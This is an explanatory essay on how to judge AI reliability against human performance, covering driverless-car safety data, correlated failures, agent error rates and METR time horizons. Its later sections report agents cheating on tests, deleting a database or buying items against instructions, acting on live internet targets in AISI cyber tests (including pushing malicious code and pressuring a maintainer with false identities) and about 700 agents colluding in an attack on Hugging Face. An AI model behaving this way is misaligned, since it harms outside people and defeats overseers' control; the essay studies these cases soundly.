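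Wu and colleagues' randomised study offers some indirect evidence that a human check can remove good advice as well as bad. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its useful suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. Wu and colleagues also warn that doctors may check a model less carefully as it becomes more accurate, which would make its remaining errors more likely to reach patients.

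Members of the public have even less to check an answer against. Mount Sinai's press release cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million people a day using ChatGPT Health for health information, and many of them presumably ask because they don't know how serious their symptoms are. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test for these tools is real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better. A study of real-world triage would have to follow people after the conversation and record whether they sought care in time.

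## Whether human experts are the right comparison

A model's rate of severe failures is hard to judge without knowing how often people in the same job fail as badly. Medical studies seldom measure this, but governments have counted road deaths for decades, so driving is a good place to compare models with people.

### Counting decisions

In 2022, language and image models were improving quickly, but no company ran driverless cars on a large scale. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) argued that this was mainly because benchmarks measure models' average performance, whereas a driverless car has to match human performance in the worst case.

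Vance's main example is driving in the US, where about one person dies for every 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or a reliability of 99.99999999% (her essay has one nine too many). She compares this with text generation models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was working on worst-case performance. Those models had reached about 99.997%, or three failures in 100,000, which is about 300,000 times the drivers' rate.

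Vance's assumption of 100 decisions a mile is hard to defend. The death rate per mile equals the number of decisions per mile, times the share of them that are wrong, times the share of wrong decisions that kill someone. Vance's calculation in effect assumes that every wrong decision is fatal. In a reply to her essay, ArthurB objected that drivers can easily correct most wrong decisions with another decision. The table keeps Vance's 100 decisions a mile and varies the share of wrong decisions that are fatal.

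| Wrong decisions that kill | Implied rate of wrong decisions | Miles between wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

In the last row, human drivers are less reliable per decision than Redwood's models were. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but it can't be the first. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates that there are 382 crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about 350 crashes for each death, and most driving mistakes presumably don't lead to a crash.

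Vance called her numbers rough but was confident that humans would come out many orders of magnitude ahead under any calculation. That seems too strong for individual decisions. Still, a replacement driver has to match the human death rate per mile, and a high benchmark score is weak evidence that it can. A driver who notices mistakes in time can have a low death rate despite making many of them. Ivan Vendrov made a similar point in another reply, saying that people avoid disaster largely by acting cautiously when confused, for example by slowing down when they see something odd ahead.

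Vance also estimated how rarely a language model would have to insult customers to match McDonald's workers. The company serves 70 million people a day. She assumed that about one incident a year makes the news and that this is a tenth of the total, which gives one insult per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in 10,000 made the news, the rate would be one in 2.5 million. Her own experience may be better evidence of how cautious companies are. When she worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, people had to approve every spoken line in advance, and the language model wasn't allowed to write any.

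### Drunk and tired drivers

ArthurB's other objection was that the human death rate includes deaths caused by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. He thought a driverless car should have to match a rested driver who is paying attention.

Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if these never overlapped, 46.5% of fatal crashes would involve none of them. Sober, attentive, rested drivers would then have at least about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, making them at most about twice as safe as average. Investigators probably miss some distraction and fatigue, so the real difference could be larger.

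Douglas_Knight replied that the mean is still what matters if robots replace all drivers, since they would replace the drunk ones too. This seems right for a government that wants fewer deaths, but it is less helpful to a careful driver deciding whether to let a car drive itself. A car with a rate of 1.0 would be slightly safer than the average driver but about twice as dangerous as someone with a rate of 0.5.

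A percentile rank can therefore also understate how much harm a system would prevent. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers have a death rate of 0.5 per 100 million miles and the other ten have a rate of 6.4, which gives a mean of 1.09. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.6 would be worse than 90% of drivers, but replacing all of them with it would cut deaths by about 45%. When a few people cause most of the harm, a system can prevent much of it without being better than a typical practitioner.

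### How many miles would show parity

To show that a driverless car is at least as safe as people, one could let it drive until a clean record would be very unlikely for a car any more dangerous than that. Kalra and Paddock use the calculation behind the rule of three, with miles in place of test questions. They take the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and look for the distance $n$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

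$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

This mileage is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the car would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and with two it would need about 580 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the minimum falls to about 224 million miles.

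Showing that a car is modestly safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. The criticism matters little in this case, because the car would have had about 43 deaths after 5 billion miles. It matters a great deal for a car with a death rate 80% below the human one, because the same formula gives about 78 million miles, and even zero deaths over that distance would not be enough to prove the car safer.

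### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The 95% reduction works out to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

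These are the company's own calculations, but other evidence is mostly consistent with them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

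The IIHS researchers had to judge which minor bumps a person would have reported, so the 68% is less certain than it looks. The figure also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 13 expected, but that difference was not statistically significant.

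The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

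The Dallas crash happened in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. If the other two deaths were the only ones in those 271.3 million miles, Waymo had two deaths where about three would be expected at the national human rate. But two deaths in that distance are also compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. The two crashes were presumably among the three that Waymo counts as serious, so we shouldn't assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

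If one instead counted only deaths that a Waymo car caused, the count would apparently be zero over 271.3 million miles, which is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. However, their human rate covers all US roads, including rural highways, and all vehicles, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the average. Waymo itself advises against comparing its cars with a national average. It leaves freeways out of its safety comparison, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

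Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the evidence comes from the company's own simulator and covers only crashes that people cause, so it couldn't reveal a kind of crash that only a driverless car would have.

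The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. They also seem likely to kill fewer people, but that is still uncertain.

Waymo uses all human drivers as its benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. It says a benchmark of sober drivers would also be valuable, but that nobody has good local figures for how many miles people drive while impaired. If alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a similar part in injury crashes, Kalra and Paddock's figures imply a benchmark about twice as strict, and Waymo would still show a large reduction in injuries against it.

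### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a thousand clinics each see one patient with the same unusual infection, which is easy to mistake for flu. If each clinic has its own doctor and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of missing it, about ten patients will get the wrong diagnosis. The other 990 or so doctors will recognise the infection, and some will warn their colleagues.

Now suppose that all the clinics rely on one model, which always makes the same diagnosis for the same infection and misses 1% of unusual infections. The expected number of wrong diagnoses is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic misses this infection and a 1% chance that all thousand do, in which case no clinic can warn the others. For independent doctors, the chance of all thousand missing it is 1 in $10^{2000}$. An error that many copies or users of one model make at once is called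 a correlated failure.

Real clinics fall somewhere between these extremes. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors at any two of $n$ clinics, and each clinic errs with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

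If each of a thousand clinics has a 1% chance of making an error on a given day, the standard deviation of the number of clinics that err is about 3 when errors are independent, 32 when the correlation between them is 0.1, and 99 when all the clinics always make the same error. Even a fairly weak correlation therefore makes days when many clinics err much more likely.

If each wrong diagnosis does a fixed amount of harm, correlation between errors does not change the expected loss. Correlation raises the expected loss when errors that happen together do more harm than the same errors spread out, as when an outbreak goes unnoticed or a hospital runs out of beds. It also makes second opinions less useful, because a patient who visits another clinic that uses the same model will probably get the same wrong diagnosis.

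This has already happened in a mild form with driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the location as a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame and mentions that Waymo had described more than a dozen similar incursions in a June recall report. Waymo said the November incident caused no injuries or collisions. Several human drivers might also follow one another past a badly placed sign, but they would not all share a weakness that made the same mistake likely at the next construction site.

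A shared system is also easier to correct. When one doctor learns from a mistake, most others don't hear about it, whereas a developer can update every copy of a model. Waymo's attempt to do this shows the advantage and its limits. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the company stopped its freeway service in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, but the problem recurred in November. California then banned the cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them. No regulator could take every human driver with a certain bad habit off the road in a day, but a fault in three taxis with human drivers wouldn't have ended freeway rides in five markets.

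### Human parity as a standard

The best argument for accepting systems that match human performance is that people also fail badly, and waiting for better systems leaves people in charge. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In medicine, some patients' alternative to AI is no doctor, and Wu and colleagues found that even the worst model's advice was safer than doing nothing.

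Others think the human record is too poor to serve as a target. In a headline about the IIHS results, Streetsblog USA (2026) called the safety bar for human drivers "way too low". Matching human performance also allows total harm to grow if a system is so cheap or convenient that people use it more. At the human death rate per mile, for example, any extra travel adds deaths. If the rate were 80% lower, people would have to travel five times as far to cancel the benefit.

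The comparison also depends on which human failures it counts. In a reply to Vance, gwern pointed out that her figures for gun safety left out suicides and murders, and that a plane crash is just as deadly when the pilot intends it. Vance answered that intentional killing is more like misalignment in an AI system (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) than like an error. Her distinction is useful for working out what went wrong, but a comparison of total harm that counts deliberate sabotage by AI agents should also count sabotage by employees.

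The most serious objection to parity, raised in several replies to Vance, is that human reliability depends on much more than the person doing the job. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars to make drivers' mistakes less dangerous, and surgeons rely on procedures that took generations to improve. As dsj put it, people make errors all the time, but institutions have safeguards that keep those errors from becoming catastrophes. A pharmacist who knows that tired doctors misplace decimal points will check for a dose ten times too high, but may not notice a reasonable dose of a drug that a model chose because it confused two patients.

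A model with the same error rate as a doctor could therefore do more harm in the same clinic, because the existing checks catch fewer of its errors. JBlack concluded from this that if AI systems can't use the procedures that make people reliable, people are still the more reliable choice. But institutions can add new checks. Waymo's cars, for instance, can request information from a remote human in confusing situations, and the company's crash figures reflect that help. A fair comparison in medicine would likewise measure patient harm in clinics where doctors work with their usual checks and in clinics where a model is used with the checks it would have in practice.

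## Long tasks and agents

A doctor can read a model's advice before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks its work. Each action is another chance for a small error to spoil the result or for the agent to do something that nobody can undo.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $s$, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the task with probability $s^n$. At 99% per step over 100 steps, that is

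$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so an agent that is nearly always right at each step fails almost two-thirds of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get about 9,999 steps in 10,000 right.

Most real tasks are more forgiving. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance of success rises to

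$$\bigl(1 - (1-s)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

At 99% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent benefits as much from fixing 90% of its errors as from making 90% fewer, so it can handle long tasks without being especially accurate at each step if it corrects most of its mistakes.

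Recovery doesn't help with errors that the agent fails to notice or can't reverse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of such an action at each step, this would happen in about one in 10,000 tasks of 100 steps, as often as Model B failed severely in the earlier example.

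### One success or all of them

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task report two quite different numbers. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 8$, pass@8 is $1 - 0.2^8$, or 99.9997%, while pass^8 is $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

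Someone attacking a computer system may need only one success. If failed attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An unreliable agent can then be nearly as dangerous as a reliable one. An offender whose plan has many steps that must all work is in a weaker position. A hospital that has an agent process eight prescriptions needs all eight to be right, so it should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

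The formulas can mislead when $p$ is an average over different tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

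Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed group. Its overall average would also be 50%, which the formula converts to a pass^8 of 0.4%. The true figure would be about 33%, because the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks. Pass@8 would be about 67%, not the 99.6% the formula gives. A user who could identify the easy third would have a very dependable agent for those tasks.

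Companies have started to publish how often their current models succeed on every one of several attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be between 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, and about 91%, if every question was equally hard for it. This difference matters a lot to an analyst who has to trust the answer without checking it.

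### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete. It estimates how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to the person's working time, and agents usually finish much faster.

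In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the task length by a factor of at least five. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the model fails on some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

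METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. When it released the set, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. The uncertainty was already large for the older Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon of 320 minutes had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

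A hospital or a bank would want to know the 99% horizon, which METR doesn't report. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Extending the type of curve METR uses through the two Mythos Preview figures gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. But the 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, and if the true figure were 32 hours, the same calculation would give less than one minute.

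*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It gives another reason to distrust this calculation: tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Human completion time is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty for AI in the range where a 99% horizon might lie.

The optimistic view that high reliability simply arrives later is plausible for ordinary failures. METR notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach 16 hours nine or ten months after the 50% horizon did. But METR's curve measures only whether an agent completes a task, so it provides no evidence about how fast destructive actions become rarer.

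METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers a program can't check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

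Some agents also pass tests by cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. Counting them as successes rewards behaviour that an employer would probably want to treat as a serious failure.

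Results from real work are much lower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times higher. (He also gives four hours, not three, as Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.)

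Part of the gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four. The rest could easily come from the messiness of real work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

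Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news article, describes a similar result on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of them. Safety filters lowered its score in some fields, but every model scored zero in law.

### Measuring whether an agent is dependable

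Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and reasoning tasks, and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Their twelve measures fall into four groups.

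| Group | What it measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied in every model, and so did the order of actions |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with tool failures and format changes, but rewording hurt some of them |
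| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher when it succeeds | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA they got no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

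The consistency measure makes progress look slower than it is in some cases. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that always fails a task gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a newer model then succeeds in three of five runs, the score for that task falls to 0.04, even though the newer model is more useful. This is a reasonable way to separate consistency from ability, but the lower score doesn't mean that the older model was the safer choice.

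Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because they don't want an average to hide rare, severe violations. However, their safety score is also an average. It weights low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one catastrophe. On this scale, the earlier Model B's worst failure would count at most four times as much as a trivial one, although it was 10,000 times as bad.

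The test is also too small to measure rare violations well, with 26 tasks run five times each, or 130 runs per model. If none of those runs contained a severe violation, the true rate could still be about 2%, or closer to 11% if an agent behaves much the same way every time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI model did the judging.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task. If an agent read another customer's private data and then issued the right refund, a check of the final result would count the task as a success, but examining every step would catch the problem.

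How reliable an agent must be depends on what happens after an error. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it runs without supervision.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail in very different ways. One might make the same mistake every time, and the other might make a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard formula from statistics:

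$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are random.

"The Hot Mess of AI" compares errors that come mostly from bias to the classic fear about misaligned AI, in which a system steadily pursues the wrong goal. It compares errors that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents. In its example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

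In the experiments, models from 2025 answered multiple-choice and safety questions and fixed software bugs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that this pattern remained after controlling for difficulty, which could otherwise have explained it by causing both long reasoning and scattered answers. Incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason longer than usual on the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more coherent, but this effect was much smaller than the rise in incoherence.

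Larger models made more coherent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't remove incoherence. They don't claim that longer reasoning makes models wrong more often, since incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

Their measure can score rare failures as almost entirely incoherent. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in a share $q$ of its attempts, with a wrong answer counted as 1 and a right answer as 0. The average squared error is $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, is $1-q$. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts is 99.9% variance, even if an agent pursued a harmful plan with great skill for several hours on that one attempt. The study is good evidence that long tasks make agents less consistent,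 but weaker evidence that their worst failures will be aimless.

Distinguishing bias from variance still helps in choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that asking a model several times and combining the answers reduces variance, although they note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. Combining answers does not change bias, just as voting did not in Kim and colleagues' maths tests. Bias is also more likely than variance to cause correlated failures.

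### Unsanctioned actions in cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. Some agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
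| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

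The percentages are less precise than they look. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. Even if they had been, nine in 43 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one agent, so counting them as separate failures would exaggerate how often agents decided to go beyond the test.

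The conditions were unusual too. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment, as Scientific American also notes. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs it had misconfigured the prompt so that the task seemed impossible without breaking the rules. The misconfigured prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

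It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). If it treated them as part of a fictional exercise, its behaviour would be less worrying as a sign of its goals, but just as harmful to those people.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day. A larger incident had occurred earlier that month, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents'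 main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them. According to a headline from Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the postmortem pointed to a lack of visibility into what the agents were doing.

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, which would be a very poor estimate of how often an agent working alone attacks a company. The agents were in contact and shared a task, so statistically this is closer to one event than to 700 independent events. It is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which the agents also helped each other.

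### From stress tests to ordinary use

A stress test deliberately makes failures more likely, so multiplying its failure rate by a model's number of users doesn't give the number of failures to expect in normal use. Engineers face a similar problem when they run a component at high temperature to make it wear out sooner. They can convert the result to normal conditions because a physical law relates temperature to wear, but nobody has such a law for AI agents.

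If a share $w$ of ordinary tasks resembled the test conditions, the rate in ordinary use would be

$$r_{\text{use}} = w \, r_{\text{test}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{test}}$ is the rate under test conditions and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rate in all other tasks. Suppose one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's test and agents misbehave in 20% of those. That would add 20 incidents per million tasks. If the rate elsewhere were one in 10,000, the other tasks would add about 100 more, and if it were zero they would add none. AISI's runs provide a rough value for $r_{\text{test}}$ and no information about the other two numbers.

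The rate in ordinary use is probably far below 8%. Public versions of the models have their filters on, most users don't set them nearly impossible hacking tasks, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. However, a company's agent may have access to real passwords and customer records, with nobody reading its activity logs. A model might also behave better when it detects a test, which would make the test understate the risk.

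The definition of a failure can change the rate even more than the conditions do. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 trials (98%) in the cybersecurity part of GDPx. That rate covers any broken rule, while AISI's 8% covers actions on the live internet outside the test's scope, so neither is a rate of serious harm.

Stress tests are much better at showing that a behaviour is possible than at measuring how often it occurs. A single run in which an agent deceives a real person for its own purposes refutes the claim that the model never would, however many runs there were. Developers can also repeat the same test on each new model, or change one condition at a time to learn whether open internet access or an impossible task affects the behaviour.

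Developers would have to monitor ordinary use to estimate how often agents take unsanctioned actions there. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 monitored tasks without a single case to show that the rate is below one task in 100,000. The monitoring would also have to catch nearly every case. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

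## Why help for unskilled offenders could matter greatly or little

Nobody asked the agents in AISI's test to attack real people, whereas misuse starts with a person's harmful request. The harm then depends on how much the model changes what that person can do. An unskilled offender intends harm but lacks the training to carry it out. A model at the 80th percentile of virologists or hackers has far more expertise than such a person, so it might help them enormously, but there are also good reasons to think it would hardly help at all.

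### Measuring help against the right baseline

Uplift is the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a model, compared with the same person without it:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

A person without the model still has the internet, books and anyone they can persuade to help, as well as the same time, money and determination as the model's user. Comparing that user with someone who has none of these would make almost any model look dangerous.

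People have argued about this baseline for years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei recalls that when his company, Anthropic, first talked about biological risks in 2023, sceptics replied that all the necessary information was already on Google. He says this was never true, because a search can find a genome but not certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. Fortune (2026) notes that he has long worried about such risks.

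How much uplift a model gives depends on more than whether its information is new. A model that repeats only public facts could give a lot of uplift if it saved someone months of searching. Even information that no website contains could give none if the person still couldn't do the work.

It also matters whether people state uplift as a ratio or a difference. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, but he doesn't give the starting likelihood. Tripling a chance of one in a million adds two in a million, while tripling a chance of 10% adds 20 percentage points.

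### Ability and motive

Amodei's main argument is that destruction on a huge scale requires both the ability and the wish to cause it, and few people have had both. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that a capable enough model would give the loner a virologist's abilities.

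He suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, though he supports this with reasoning and a few famous cases, not data. The argument holds even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose one American in a million, regardless of training, wanted to release a plague. That would be about 340 people. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and the higher one is in the tens of thousands. If the number were 30,000, there would be only about a 3% chance that even one of them wanted to release a plague. Because so few Americans have the skill, nearly everyone who wanted to do it would lack it.

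Amodei believes models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the entire process of making a biological weapon. He worries less about models providing individual facts than about a model guiding someone for weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer.

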